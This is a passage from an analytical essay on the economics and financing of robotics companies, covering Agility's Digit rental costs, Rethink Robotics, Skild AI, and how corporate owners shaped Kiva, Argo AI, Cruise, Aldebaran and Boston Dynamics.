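Agility has been more open than Skild about its prices because a company preparing to list has to publish its accounts. In an interview published by Playground Global, which has invested in Agility, Agility's chief executive Peggy Johnson contrasts its robot Digit, which does paid work, with rival robots that make coffee and do backflips.

Crowe (2026) reports in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* that a customer can rent the next version of Digit for about $8,500 a month plus a $25,000 deployment fee, or buy it for about $200,000 plus a $20,000 fee and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance. Over the five years that Agility expects a robot to last, renting brings in about $535,000 and selling about $400,000.

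Agility has put Digit's operating cost at $10 to $12 an hour and said it could fall to $2 or $3 as production grows. It compares the robot with a worker who costs $30 an hour including benefits. Beer warns against confusing the operating cost with what the customer pays. The monthly fee is fixed, so the customer's hourly price depends on how many hours the robot works.

*Agility Robotics* (Sankar, 2026), a venture investor's analysis of the company's stock-market filing, gives enough detail to work out both. Digit costs about $150,000 to build, $15,000 to deliver and install, and $15,000 a year to service. The table assumes a five-day week.

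| | One shift a day | Two shifts a day |
|---|---|---|
| Hours a month | 173 | 347 |
| Customer's fee per hour | $49 | $24.50 |
| Agility's cost per hour if Digit lasts five years | $23 | $11.50 |
| Agility's cost per hour if Digit lasts three years | $34 | $17 |

Agility's figure of $10 to $12 matches the case where Digit works two shifts a day for five years, though the company may have reached it with other assumptions. Few warehouses will keep a robot that busy, and many run one shift in quiet months. Charging also limits the hours. The Robot Report quotes Johnson as saying that an earlier Digit needed one hour of charging for every two of work, which allows at most 16 hours of work a day, or exactly two shifts.

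The $30 wage also favours the robot. Sankar starts from the median American pay for warehouse labour, about $18.40 an hour, and estimates a full cost of $24 to $28. Renting Digit breaks even at 283 hours a month if labour costs $30 an hour, but at $24 it takes 354 hours, slightly more than two shifts.

Agility's comparison also leaves out the robot's speed. Beer points out that a robot working at half a person's pace costs twice its hourly rate for the same output, so the two-shift rate of $24.50 an hour would become $49 for each hour of human work replaced. The customer may also need floor space to keep people at a distance and someone to clear jams. The five-year life is untested too. Agility wrote down the value of its equipment, mostly robots, by $2.8 million in 2025, which Sankar takes as a sign that older Digits are going out of use early.

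The operating cost of $10 to $12 an hour excludes research and overheads, which are large at this stage. Digit has worked about 65,000 hours at nine customer sites, and Agility's operating expenses for 2025 alone come to about $1,700 for each of those hours. That figure is an unfair way to judge a company that expects to spread its research over thousands of robots, but it shows how much the operating cost leaves out.

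So far renting has produced very little income. Agility had net sales of $1.8 million in 2025, and Sankar calculates that 87% came from robots sold outright. Rental income was at most $213,349, enough to rent one robot for 25 months at the new rate. Nearly two thirds of sales were to parties with a stake in Agility, including an investor who ordered five robots at $210,000 each. The goods and services Agility sold cost it two and a half times what customers paid for them.

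Rent could eventually make Agility less dependent on investors, but like Aescape, it needs their cash first. A rented Digit brings in about $87,000 a year after servicing. Agility used about $100 million in cash in 2025, so it would need to rent out roughly 1,150 robots to cover a year like that. Building them would cost more than $170 million before any rent came in. Lenders could supply part of that, but Sankar finds no equipment loans in the filing.

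Agility has one large order, worth more than $300 million over three years for 1,000 robots. According to GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, the total depends on milestones that Agility has yet to reach. As the robots go to work, the buyer also receives warrants, which are rights to buy Agility's shares at a set price. In effect, Agility is giving its customer part of the company in return for the order.

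### Rethink Robotics

Beer defends selling narrow products first by pointing to companies that promised general-purpose robots. K-Scale Labs closed in November 2025, Cartwheel Robotics closed in February 2026, and Sanctuary AI stopped making hardware in June. But robotics companies with products on sale also fail, and Rethink Robotics is the best-known case.

Rodney Brooks, an MIT roboticist who had co-founded the vacuum-cleaner maker iRobot, started Rethink in Boston in 2008. Four years later the company began selling Baxter, a robot with two arms and a screen for a face, for about $22,000. Rethink meant it for small factories that couldn't afford an ordinary industrial robot and an engineer to program it. A worker taught Baxter a job by guiding its arm through the steps. Springs in the joints let it detect a collision and stop, so it could work beside people without a cage.

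The springs also made Baxter slow and imprecise. Its hand could miss a target by several millimetres, which doesn't matter when dropping parts into a carton but rules out placing a part in a cutting machine. Many factories that might have bought Baxter wanted a robot for precise work like that. A good number of Baxters went to universities. Rethink cut staff at the end of 2013 and released Sawyer, a more precise robot with one arm, in 2015. Sales still fell short, and Rethink, which had raised about $150 million, closed in October 2018 after a planned acquisition failed.

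The success of Universal Robots suggests that selling early was not what made Baxter fail. The Danish company sold its first arm in 2008, four years before Baxter, to similar factories. The arm cost more than Baxter and had no face, but it could return to the same spot within about a tenth of a millimetre. The test-equipment company Teradyne bought Universal Robots in 2015 for $285 million. Customers were willing to pay for a robot that could do the work they needed.

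Rethink's trouble was that its technology wasn't ready for the work factories would pay for, and sales exposed the problem more than they caused it. Rethink spent four years developing Baxter before selling one. A few customers in 2010 might have told Brooks that they cared more about precision than a friendly face, which is the kind of lesson advocates of early sales have in mind. Rethink eventually learned this from customers and built Sawyer, but by then Universal Robots had a long lead. Supporters of research before revenue can answer that Rethink had less money for a better arm because it had to support Baxters and pay sales staff. That may well have slowed Sawyer down, but it doesn't explain why Baxter disappointed.

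### The installer problem

Karol Hausman's warning about warehouse-picking companies also applies to companies whose products work. Each customer wants something slightly different, so the engineers end up installing custom systems. That can be a decent business, but its costs grow with every new customer, and investors won't pay 140 times revenue for it.

Skild replies that each installation should need less custom work than the one before. Its engineers train a general model, adapt copies of it to particular jobs, and feed what the copies learn back into the general model. Gupta said that at Nvidia's Houston factory, the team needed three days of data collection to reach 95% accuracy with the earlier model, but reached 98.9% after three hours with S1. At one task a minute, that would cut failures in an eight-hour shift from 24 to about five.

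This is a real improvement, although the evidence comes from one site and from the company's co-founder. S1 does much worse on work it hasn't seen before. In Skild's tests on unfamiliar tasks with many steps, it completed about 66% of the steps, against 9% for a comparable model. If one failed step ruins the job, it would finish a ten-step task less than 2% of the time. Skild's robots can sometimes recover from errors, so the true figure is probably higher, but no factory could use S1 for such tasks without further training. Skild concedes that production speed and reliability may require this training, and that the last 5% of performance takes far more effort than the first 95%. Engineers tend to add custom grippers and special rules to achieve that last 5%.

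Skild hasn't published how many hours of engineering each new customer takes, a figure that would settle whether it is becoming a software company. If the first installations took 2,000 hours each and the sixtieth took 200, it is becoming one, but if the sixtieth also took 2,000, it is an installer with an unusually good model.

Skild is trying to hand some of the work of deploying robots to others. ABB, Universal Robots and Mobile Industrial Robots are building its model into their own machines, much as Physical Intelligence leaves applications to its partners. But Skild has also taken on installers of its own. Pathak told Oitzman that the company bought Fetch mainly for its team, which has years of experience deploying robots.

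Fetch's history fits Hausman's warning. Melonee Wise founded the company in 2014, and it became a leading seller of self-driving warehouse carts. Zebra bought it for $291 million in 2021, a respectable price for a seven-year-old company. Fetch's main product was still a cart when Zebra decided to wind the business down. Skild AI now plans to combine Fetch's warehouse software with its own model to automate moving goods from one container to another; people still do most of this work in warehouses (Skild AI, 2026).

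## The case for an industrial backer

A strategic investor can sometimes meet the needs of both research-first companies and those that sell early. It can wait for returns while research continues, and it can be a customer willing to accept a rough machine. A carmaker that buys shares in a robot startup can also let it test on a real assembly line, help it buy motors cheaply and order its first fifty robots. Hyundai has gone further and controls the robot maker Boston Dynamics.

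An industrial backer can also tolerate losses. Unlike a venture fund, a carmaker gains when the robot saves money in its own plants, so it can sensibly fund a project that looks poor on the startup's accounts alone. *Strategic versus Financial Investors* (Arping and Falconieri, 2009) argues that a corporation's strategic goals weaken its threat to end a startup that performs badly. A slow research project may therefore survive a bad year, but a founder who expects the money to keep coming has less to fear from missing a target.

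### When the backer's interests match

Whether a corporation makes a good investor depends on how the startup's success would affect the corporation's own business. *A theory of strategic venture investing* (Hellmann, 2002) analyzes this with a model in which a founder chooses between a corporation and an independent venture fund. The startup's product can be a complement, which raises the value of the corporation's business, or a substitute, which takes sales away from it.

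For example, a corporation might own 20% of a robot startup. If it spends $5 million lending the startup its engineers, and this makes the startup worth $30 million more, the corporation's stake gains $6 million in value. Any further gain depends on the corporation's other business.

| Startup's product | Gain on the shares | Effect on the corporation's own business | Cost of helping | Net result |
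|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complement | +$6M | +$15M | −$5M | +$16M |
| Mild substitute | +$6M | −$4M | −$5M | −$3M |
| Strong substitute | +$6M | −$40M | −$5M | −$39M |

If the startup's product complements the corporation's own, the corporation will send its engineers without being asked. If the product is a substitute, the corporation will keep them on other work. A contract can oblige it to deliver 500 motors by June, but can hardly oblige it to send its best people or to care about the result. If contracts could cover such things, the founder would have no reason to turn the corporation down.

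A venture fund has no business of its own to protect. Suppose its help is worth less than the corporation's, adding $20 million to the startup's value and costing the fund $3 million. The fund's 20% share of the gain is $4 million, so it will help, and the founder of a mild substitute is better off with the fund, which matches Hellmann's result. For a strong substitute, he finds that the founder should take both investors, with the fund as the active lead and the corporation as a passive partner. Founders do worst with a mild substitute, because a corporation with $40 million to lose will pay a good deal for a share in a product that might replace its own, but one with $4 million to lose will not.

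It can be hard to tell whether a robotics startup's product is a complement to its investor's business or a substitute for it. Samsung owns shares in Skild AI, and at the end of 2024 it agreed to become the largest shareholder in Rainbow Robotics, a South Korean robot maker. Skild's model is a complement if Rainbow's robots run on it, and a substitute if Rainbow's engineers build their own. Driverless cars are similarly ambiguous for a carmaker, which could sell thousands of them to taxi fleets but then sell fewer cars to city dwellers.

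### Startups that take the risk

A corporate investor also gets a close look at the technology, and may copy it. In *Swimming with Sharks*, Katila, Rosenberger and Eisenhardt studied when startups accept this risk. They followed 701 American ventures in medicine, biotechnology, communications, electronics and software through 4,077 funding rounds between 1979 and 2003. Corporations took part in about one round in five. More than half the ventures had a corporate investor at some point, but only 2% had one in every round.

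Startups were more likely to take corporate money when they needed a lot of it, and when they worked in industries that require expensive factories. They were no more likely to take it in industries that depend on advertising, perhaps because a startup can get marketing help through an ordinary sales agreement without giving up shares. Robotics companies need a lot of money and usually a factory, so on this evidence they are natural candidates for corporate investment.

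The founders protected themselves mainly by waiting, and tended to bring in corporations in later rounds, when the product already existed and other investors could resist pressure. Trade secrets also made corporate investment more likely, but had a smaller effect. Patents made no measurable difference, and the researchers suggest that filing one can reveal too much to competitors. One venture capitalist told them that a company that takes corporate money too early becomes "a development arm for the corporation".

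Many corporate investors told Katila and colleagues that they preferred not to have a board seat, because a director has a legal duty to the startup that can conflict with the interests of the director's employer. A former head of the computer maker Sun's venture arm said that the interests of a corporation and a venture "are seldom, if ever, aligned".

The study explains who takes the money, but not how it affected them. Masulis and Nahata's *Financial Contracting with Strategic Investors* comes a little closer to measuring the effects, using startups that had corporate investors and later went public. It classed 45% of the corporate investors as competitors of the startup. Founders gave those competitors less power on the board and charged them more for their shares, much as Hellmann's model predicts. But startups that a corporate investor had ruined would never have gone public, so the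 sample probably makes these deals look safer than they were.

### Holding a stake and owning the company

These studies mostly concern minority stakes. A corporation that owns 15% of a startup can advise it and buy from it, and may be able to veto a few decisions. Unless the contract says otherwise, it can't stop the startup from selling to the corporation's competitors. Its strongest threat is to refuse to invest in the next round, which hurts the startup but leaves the founder free to look for other investors.

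A full owner can decide what the engineers build and who may buy it. It also keeps all of the gains, so it has more reason to spend. In the invented example, a corporation with a 20% stake gained $6 million from a $30 million improvement, while a full owner would gain $30 million. Even if the improved product were a mild substitute that cost the owner's other business $4 million, the improvement would still be well worth supporting.

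That support also makes the startup dependent on one backer. Park and Steensma (2012), in *When does corporate venture capital add value for new ventures?*, point out that even a minority investor can tie a startup to its own factories and sales channels when the startup would do better using others. A fully owned startup may have nobody else to turn to. The best-known industrial backers in robotics have usually held control, so their histories are mainly evidence about ownership rather than minority investment.

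### Kiva

Mick Mountz founded Kiva Systems in Massachusetts in 2003, after working for Webvan, an online grocer that went bankrupt. Kiva made squat robots that slid under a set of shelves, lifted it and carried it to a worker, who no longer had to walk the aisles. It sold them to any company with a warehouse, and the buyers included Staples, Saks Fifth Avenue and Gap (Martinez, 2012).

Amazon (2012) announced in March that it would buy Kiva for about $775 million in cash. It said the robots would improve productivity by bringing products directly to employees. Mountz said he was delighted that Amazon would support Kiva's growth so that Kiva could offer customers better solutions. But Amazon stopped selling the robots to other companies, and existing customers had to find alternatives as their contracts ran out. For some years there was nothing comparable to buy, according to a 2016 article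 in the Star Tribune, for which Amazon declined to comment.

The purchase made sense because the robots could save Amazon money in its own warehouses. The same article cites a Deutsche Bank estimate that they saved $22 million in a new warehouse. At that rate, the savings from about 35 warehouses would cover the purchase price, excluding the cost of the robots. Amazon could get these savings by installing the robots, while a financial investor would have needed Kiva to earn that money from customers.

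Amazon had about 30,000 of these robots by 2016 and, by its own count, more than 520,000 ten years after the purchase. In mid-2025 it passed one million robots of all kinds in more than 300 buildings, according to Automated Warehouse's *Amazon deploys 1 millionth robot, launches new AI foundation model*. An owner with so many machines can profit from improvements that would hardly matter to a startup. Amazon expects its new AI model, which coordinates the robots, to make their travel 10% more efficient, according to Field Technologies Online's *Amazon Launches A New AI Foundation Model To Power Its Robotic Fleet* (2025). That would be like adding about 20 robots to a fleet of 200, or tens of thousands to Amazon's.

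The companies that lost their supplier had a harder time. Quiet Logistics, which shipped clothes for brands such as Zara, had built its business and software around Kiva's robots. Its co-founder Bruce Welty had joked to his board that they would be in trouble if Amazon bought Kiva. IndustryWeek's *Amazon’s Robot War Keeps Spreading* (2017) describes how Quiet hired scientists to build a replacement and in 2015 spun out Locus Robotics, which raised $8 million and began selling robots to others. The article also names Fetch, the warehouse robot maker that Skild later bought, among the companies in the race that Amazon's purchase set off.

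Handling single items is the skill that a general-purpose robot needs most, and Amazon has been slower to develop it. In October 2026, *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (具身志, 2026) relayed an interview in which Amazon's head of robotics said that most of the company's robots move things and only a few thousand are arms that grasp products or parcels. One of these arms, Vulcan, reaches into crowded shelves. In the first three months of 2025, it succeeded in 4,690 of 5,157 attempts, or 91%, but it passed about 19% of requests to people because it couldn't plan a way to take the item. If that share comes on top of the failed attempts, Vulcan finished roughly 73 of every 100 requests. Each failure can send a whole set of shelves on an extra trip.

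So Amazon did narrow Kiva's goals, at least for a time, to what its own warehouses needed first. It has since spent heavily on harder problems, and it plans to more than double its number of robotic arms in 2026. A large owner can also drop a product without closing the company that made it. In October 2025, *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon's latest robotics and AI technology* (Greenawalt, 2025) presented Blue Jay, a system of several coordinated arms. A February 2026 update to the article reported that Amazon had stopped using Blue Jay but would use its technology elsewhere. A startup whose only product lasted four months would probably have closed.

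### Argo AI

Bryan Salesky and Peter Rander founded Argo AI in Pittsburgh in 2016. Salesky had led hardware development for Google's driverless cars, and Rander had worked on Uber's. In February 2017 Ford promised Argo $1 billion over five years. Ford wanted Argo to write the software for a driverless car that Ford planned to launch in 2021, and thought Argo might later license the system to other companies. In 2019 Volkswagen agreed to invest $2.6 billion, made up of $1 billion in cash and its own driverless-car unit in Munich. The deal valued Argo at more than $7 billion. The two carmakers held equal stakes and together controlled the company.

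Argo's industrial backing looked about as strong as a company could get. It had two large carmakers as customers in different markets, each with factories and a reason to want the product. In May 2022 Argo began running driverless cars in Miami and Austin. Five months later both carmakers stopped funding it, and Argo, which had around 2,000 employees, closed.

Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said that profitable driverless cars at scale were a long way off and that Ford wouldn't necessarily have to create the technology itself. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion and moved its spending to systems that assist a human driver, which it could sell sooner. It later hired several hundred former Argo engineers to work on these systems. Volkswagen said it would concentrate on other partners, including Bosch and the Chinese chip company Horizon Robotics.

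Having two backers gave Argo limited protection because both were carmakers. Both were paying for the change to electric cars, so they had reason to look for savings at the same time. Ford also said that Argo had been unable to attract new investors. A third carmaker would have been buying into a company that two of its competitors controlled, and a venture fund would have had reason to doubt that it could later sell its shares.

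Arping and Falconieri claim that strategic investors struggle to stop funding a company, yet Ford stopped funding Argo. Both can be true if a carmaker's willingness to keep funding a company depends on how much it expects the technology to help its main business. Once Ford believed it could buy driverless software from someone else, Argo was worth no more to Ford than the value of its shares, and Argo needed more money every year.

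### Cruise

In March 2016, General Motors bought Cruise, a San Francisco startup that Kyle Vogt founded in 2013. Press reports put the price at around $1 billion. GM said it wanted to speed up its work on driverless cars. It kept Cruise as a separate unit and let others invest in it. In 2018, SoftBank's Vision Fund agreed to invest $2.25 billion, with $900 million at the start and $1.35 billion once the cars were ready for commercial use. Honda promised $750 million for shares and about $2 billion more over 12 years towards developing a vehicle.

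SoftBank never paid the second part. In March 2022, GM bought SoftBank's stake for $2.1 billion and invested the $1.35 billion itself. The Vision Fund had more than doubled its money in less than four years, a return of about 25% a year. GM, which was supposed to benefit from the technology whatever the shares were worth, took on SoftBank's share of the risk.

In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and dragged her about six metres. California suspended Cruise's permits and accused the company of withholding footage of the dragging. Cruise stopped its cars across the country, and Vogt resigned. GM kept funding Cruise for another year. In December 2024 it ended the robotaxi work, citing the time and money needed to expand the business and growing competition. It had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise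 and expected the decision to save over $1 billion a year.

Cruise's own conduct therefore contributed heavily to the outcome, and an independent company might not have survived the accident. GM moved Cruise's engineers to the driver-assistance systems it sells in ordinary cars. Honda, as a minority investor, could not do the same, and its plan to start a taxi service in Tokyo with Cruise's cars in 2026 ended when GM withdrew its support.

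### Aldebaran

Bruno Maisonnier founded Aldebaran in Paris in 2005. The company made Nao, a 58-centimetre humanoid that universities and schools used for research and teaching. It was also working on Romeo, a larger robot meant to help elderly people at home. In 2012 SoftBank, then mainly a mobile-phone operator in Japan, bought about 80% of Aldebaran for roughly $100 million.

Masayoshi Son, SoftBank's founder, said he wanted affectionate robots that could make people smile. Aldebaran built him Pepper, which appeared in 2014. It stood about 1.2 metres tall, moved on wheels and talked to people, but could do almost no physical work. SoftBank put Peppers in its phone shops to greet customers. In 2015 it began selling them to Japanese households for 198,000 yen, about $1,600 at the time, plus monthly fees that added up to more than four times the purchase price over three years. The same year,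 Aldebaran's founder, Bruno Maisonnier, left and SoftBank raised its stake to about 95%.

SoftBank gave Aldebaran the help an industrial backer is supposed to give. It brought in the manufacturer Foxconn to build the Pepper robot, put Peppers in its own shops and covered years of losses. But a robot greeter doesn't make a phone company's service much more valuable, so SoftBank had little to gain unless outside customers bought Peppers too, and few did. Production stopped in 2020 after about 27,000 robots, and in 2022 SoftBank sold the French business to United Robotics Group, a German company. A French court ordered Aldebaran's liquidation in June 2025.

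SoftBank remained interested in robots, and later backed Skild and tried to buy ABB's robot division. But it had changed its mind about which robots were worth having, which left a company it had reshaped around its earlier idea with few alternatives.

### Three ways the backer's plans took over

The table sorts the four companies by what their backers did to them.

| Company | Backer's position | Money | Length of backing | Outcome |
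|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiva | Amazon, full owner | $775M to buy it, then billions on robotics | Over 14 years, continuing | Goals narrowed to Amazon's warehouses; technology absorbed |
| Argo AI | Ford and Volkswagen, joint control | $3.6B promised | Under 6 years | Funding cut when both changed their plans; some staff absorbed |
| Cruise | General Motors, about 90% at the end | Over $10B | Almost 9 years | Funding cut after an accident and a change of plan; technology absorbed |
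| Aldebaran | SoftBank, about 80%, later 95% | About $100M at first | About 10 years | Goals narrowed to Pepper; then sold |

Three of these backers, Ford, Volkswagen and GM, gave up after periods that a venture fund could also have managed, but they spent more in that time. Almost no venture fund could have paid what GM spent on Cruise. Industrial backers may therefore differ from venture funds more in wealth than in patience, although robotics can need both.

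Amazon has stayed longest, and its robots were saving it money soon after the purchase. It didn't have to fund years of research first, because Kiva already had a working product and paying customers, while the carmakers bought technology that was still unproven. Kiva also fits the finding of Katila and colleagues that waiting protects a startup, though here it protected the product, and Kiva lost its customers and its plans to sell more widely after the sale.

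### The reply from the other side

Supporters of industrial backers can fairly say that four famous cases prove little, because independent startups often close too. Rethink Robotics closed without ever having a corporate owner. Among driverless-vehicle companies, Starsky Robotics closed in 2020 when it couldn't raise more money, and Embark, which listed in 2021 at a value of about $5 billion, sold itself for $71 million two years later. Argo and Cruise at least put cars on the road with nobody at the wheel.

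They can also point to Waymo's working robotaxis. The company started inside Google in 2009, and its parent, Alphabet, funded it alone for more than ten years before letting in outside investors. This suggests that a corporate owner can support a company for longer than any kind of fund can. But Alphabet's advertising business earned far more than either carmaker did, and Alphabet didn't have to choose between driverless cars and a new range of electric ones. Founders considering a corporate backer would benefit from studying its accounts as carefully as the contract it offers.

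Kiva is the hardest of the four to judge. As an independent company, it might have sold robots to hundreds of warehouses, and its customers would not have spent years looking for a replacement. It might also have run short of money, since its robots were expensive and most retailers were slow to automate. Even in 2016, according to the Star Tribune, Walmart, Macy's and Target had yet to use robots widely in their warehouses. Amazon built a fleet based on Kiva's idea that no independent maker of warehouse robots has come close to matching, but it kept all the robots for its own use.

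## Boston Dynamics under the US military, Google, SoftBank and Hyundai

Boston Dynamics offers better evidence of what the same engineers would build for different backers than Kiva, Argo AI, Cruise or Aldebaran, which each did most of their work for one set of backers. It has made legged robots for more than thirty years, first on contracts from the US military and then under Google, SoftBank and Hyundai in turn. Marc Raibert and Robert Playter, who had both been there since the 1990s, led it until February 2026, so its management stayed mostly the same through the changes of owner.

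| Funder | Price | What the funder wanted | Main robots | On sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US military, 1992–2013 | Contracts | Machines that could keep up with soldiers | BigDog, LS3, first Atlas | Research, simulation software |
| Google, 2013–2017 | Undisclosed | A robotics division, later a product within a few years | SpotMini, second Atlas, Handle | No robots |
| SoftBank, 2017–2021 | About $165M | Robots it could sell | Spot, Handle, Stretch | Spot, Pick |
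| Hyundai, since 2021 | $880M for 80% | Robots for factories and warehouses | Spot, Stretch, electric Atlas | Spot, Stretch |

### Two decades of military contracts

Raibert founded Boston Dynamics in 1992 while he was at MIT's Leg Laboratory, where he built machines that kept their balance by hopping. Bartneck (2022) recounts in the podcast episode *The Story Of Boston Dynamics* that the company left the university altogether in 1995 and relied on contracts from the US military and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It also developed 3D simulation software.

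The military wanted a robot that could carry a soldier's load over ground too rough for a truck. BigDog, a four-legged robot with a petrol engine, could climb wooded hillsides and recover its footing after a kick. LS3, a larger version, could carry about 180 kilograms. DARPA also paid for the first Atlas, a humanoid introduced in 2013 for a contest between robots that might work at disaster sites.

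Ackerman remarked to a company executive in 2020 that these projects came with few commercial expectations (*“Boston Dynamics Will Continue to Be Boston Dynamics,” Company Says*). That freed the engineers to spend years on balance, but the contracts still determined the robots' purpose, and a laboratory that had studied hopping and running in general now built robotic pack animals. The Marine Corps, the intended user, shelved LS3 in 2015, partly because its engine was loud enough to give away a patrol's position.

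Military money supported the company for about four times as long as Hyundai has owned it so far. The money came one contract at a time, and DARPA could have stopped after any of them. The contracts still paid for lasting technology. Michael Perry, the executive Ackerman interviewed, traced the company's compact actuators, the parts that move a robot's joints, back to BigDog and LS3.

### Google's shopping spree

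Google bought Boston Dynamics in December 2013 for an undisclosed sum. It was the eighth or ninth robotics company, depending on the count, that Google had bought in about six months. Andy Rubin, who had co-founded Android, grouped the companies in a division called Replicant. The others included Schaft, which made a humanoid for disaster work; Meka, which made research humanoids; Redwood Robotics, which designed robot arms; and Industrial Perception, a Willow Garage spin-off that worked on cameras and arms for loading and unloading trucks.

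Google did not want to be a military contractor, so Boston Dynamics lost its main source of income. According to Bartneck's podcast, the company then cost Google around $50 million a year. Alphabet, which became Google's parent in 2015, had revenue of about $75 billion that year, so the annual cost of Boston Dynamics equaled roughly six hours of Alphabet's revenue.

Rubin let the research continue, but left Google in October 2014. Jonathan Rosenberg, who later headed the division, said it could not spend more than 30% of its resources on things that might take ten years to sell. Alphabet put Boston Dynamics up for sale in 2016, and eventually sold or closed all the robotics startups Rubin had bought.

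Google was still rich and still owned Boston Dynamics after Rubin left, but its attitude to a ten-year project reversed within about a year. Alphabet's patience varied by project, since it funded Waymo throughout this period at far greater cost. Driverless taxis had an obvious market if they worked, while in 2015 nobody could say with much confidence who would buy a walking robot.

Under Google, Boston Dynamics stopped building robotic pack animals and in 2016 showed SpotMini, a quiet electric robot about the size of a large dog. It also introduced a lighter, battery-powered Atlas that year and, in early 2017, Handle, which balanced on two wheels and could lift heavy boxes. Google didn't sell any of these robots, but a version of SpotMini later became Boston Dynamics' first commercial robot.

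### SoftBank and the first sales

SoftBank bought Boston Dynamics in 2017. Bartneck's podcast variously gives the price as $165 million, $166 million and $188 million. SoftBank already owned the robot maker Aldebaran and was trying to sell its Pepper robots. Raibert said he was excited to be part of SoftBank's "bold vision", much as he had been excited about Google's resources four years earlier.

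According to Perry, the company began becoming a commercial organisation in 2018. It put Spot, which grew out of SpotMini, on general sale in June 2020 at about $75,000 for the basic version. By December about 400 were in use in places such as power stations, building sites and mines, where their ability to climb stairs helped them carry cameras and other sensors around. At list price, 400 robots would have brought in about $30 million, less than the $50 million that the company had reportedly cost Google in a single year.

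Perry gave an example of how selling a robot changes its engineering. An early Spot that slipped would flail its legs to stay upright. This is dangerous near a customer's staff, so the engineers had to work out when Spot should lock its limbs and fall instead, which they would not have needed to do for a video. Boston Dynamics also took on less glamorous work, such as Pick, a vision system that helps a robot arm unload boxes from a pallet.

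Handle started as a simpler way to move boxes than Atlas, which Perry said was good at the job but complicated and expensive. The company tried Handle at customers' sites in 2019, redesigned it, and then dropped it in favour of Stretch, an arm on a wheeled base that doesn't need to balance. Atlas stayed in the laboratory. Perry called it "the Formula 1 of robots" and said the company had no immediate plans to sell it, because its value lay in solving hard problems and using the solutions in other machines.

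SoftBank agreed to sell control of Boston Dynamics to Hyundai in December 2020, six months after Spot went on sale, at a valuation of $1.1 billion. That was more than six times what SoftBank had paid, although it had also covered running costs that it didn't publish. It was selling assets that year to raise cash after heavy losses elsewhere. A Hyundai banker on Bartneck's podcast attributed the higher price partly to a general rise in technology valuations and partly to the team's potential. SoftBank had pushed for products like a strategic investor, but its gain and quick sale would have suited a venture fund.

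### What Hyundai bought

Woo reported in *Hyundai Motor Acquires 'Boston Dynamics' for 960 Billion KRW* that Hyundai paid $880 million for 80% of Boston Dynamics. The deal closed on 21 June 2021. Three companies in the group together took 60% of Boston Dynamics, and Euisun Chung, the group's chairman, bought 20% with his own money.

Boston Dynamics' *Opening a New Chapter in the Robotics and Mobility Industry* (2020), the joint announcement, describes Hyundai's plans for logistics robots, service robots and links with driverless cars and flying taxis. Hyundai also hoped to develop humanoids "over time", for jobs such as caring for hospital patients. Boston Dynamics would get access to Hyundai's factories and customers. Perry said Hyundai's immediate focus was to continue with Spot, Handle and Atlas as they were.

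In its first three years or so under Hyundai, Boston Dynamics put Stretch on sale and kept demonstrating somersaults with Atlas, which it had compared to a racing car. In April 2024 it retired the hydraulic Atlas and showed an electric one meant for industrial work. In January 2026 it unveiled a production version, intended to work shifts in a car factory.

Losses grew along with these plans. Boston Dynamics lost 440.5 billion won in 2024 and 528.4 billion won (about $390 million) in 2025, when its revenue was 150.1 billion won, according to Bizhankook's *Boston Dynamics' Valuation Approaches 30 Trillion Won*. That revenue was about sixty times Agility's, but Boston Dynamics spent roughly four and a half won for every won it took in.

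These figures come from a filing by Hyundai Glovis, the group's logistics company and a Boston Dynamics shareholder. *Exclusive-IPO for humanoid robot maker Boston Dynamics unlikely in 2027, executive says* (2026), a Reuters story carried by KSL, uses the filing to put the total loss from 2021 to 2025 at nearly 1.7 trillion won. *보스턴다이나믹스 IPO 속도 조절…현대차, 아틀라스 ‘3만대 양산’ 먼저* (송, 2026) gives 1.7558 trillion won from the same filing. Both totals are around $1.3 billion, and more than half of the loss came in the last two years. The average yearly loss is about five times what Google reportedly spent.

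Hyundai can afford to fund Boston Dynamics, but the robot company keeps needing more money. Hyundai's parts maker, Hyundai Mobis, earned an operating profit of 914.1 billion won in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *현대모비스, 3분기 영업익 9141억원·17.2%↑…“11월 아틀라스 액추에이터 시제품 생산”* (권, 2026). *Hyundai Motor Group moves to make Boston Dynamics a full subsidiary* (Jung, 2026) quotes an analyst who expected Boston Dynamics to use up the 1.3 trillion won from its last share issue by the end of 2026 and to need two or three more issues before a listing. The analyst also thought Hyundai would look for outside strategic investors, including Google, which had sold the company nine years earlier.

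### Four robots a month and a plan for 30,000 a year

Hyundai has set a schedule for results, which no earlier owner is known to have done. In its July statement, Hyundai Motor Group (2026) said it planned to use Atlas from 2028 at its car plant in Georgia, in the US. Atlas would first sort parts into the order the assembly line needs them, a job called parts sequencing. It is supposed to help assemble components by 2030, subject to "continued technology validation" and business needs.

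Sequencing is a sensible first task for Atlas because the parts and their order are known in advance, the work repeats, and mistakes are easier to fix before a part goes into a car. Hyundai can also gather data on thousands of hours of work before any outside company has to trust the robot. Atlas was in training at the Georgia plant by October 2026, according to The Korea Daily's *Atlas Humanoid Robot* (2026).

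Reuters reports that Hyundai wants a factory able to build 30,000 robots a year by 2028. 송 cites an interview in which Chung gave 2030 as the date for making up to 30,000 Atlas robots a year, so the 2028 figure may refer to the factory's capacity and the 2030 figure to its actual output. In early 2026 Boston Dynamics was making about four Atlas robots a month, according to former employees quoted by Jones (2026) in *C-suite exodus at Boston Dynamics*. Making 30,000 a year, or 2,500 a month, would be a more than 600-fold increase. Output would have to double about every four months to reach that rate by the end of 2028, or about every six and a half months to reach it by the 2030 date.

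A product can grow this fast when it starts from almost nothing, and the first doublings are the easiest. The supply of parts could limit growth. 권 reported that Hyundai Mobis would make its first prototype actuators for Atlas in November 2026. Demand could also limit it. Hyundai has talked of putting "tens of thousands" of humanoids into its own plants, which could absorb about a year of full production, but only if the robots work well enough to be worth using. Kim Hyun-su, a fund manager in Seoul, told Reuters that getting robots to dance is easy compared with getting them to carry heavy loads in a plant.

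Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Hyundai to buy SoftBank’s last Boston Dynamics stake for $325m* that all near-term production of Atlas was earmarked for the Hyundai group. Amazon similarly kept Kiva's robots for itself, but Hyundai hasn't shut out other customers. The chipmaker GlobalFoundries will test Atlas at its production site in 2027, according to Newspim's *현대차 보스턴다이나믹스, 반도체 공장에 '아틀라스' 투입…내년 현장 테스트* (2026). Boston Dynamics has always supplied Spot and Stretch to other companies.

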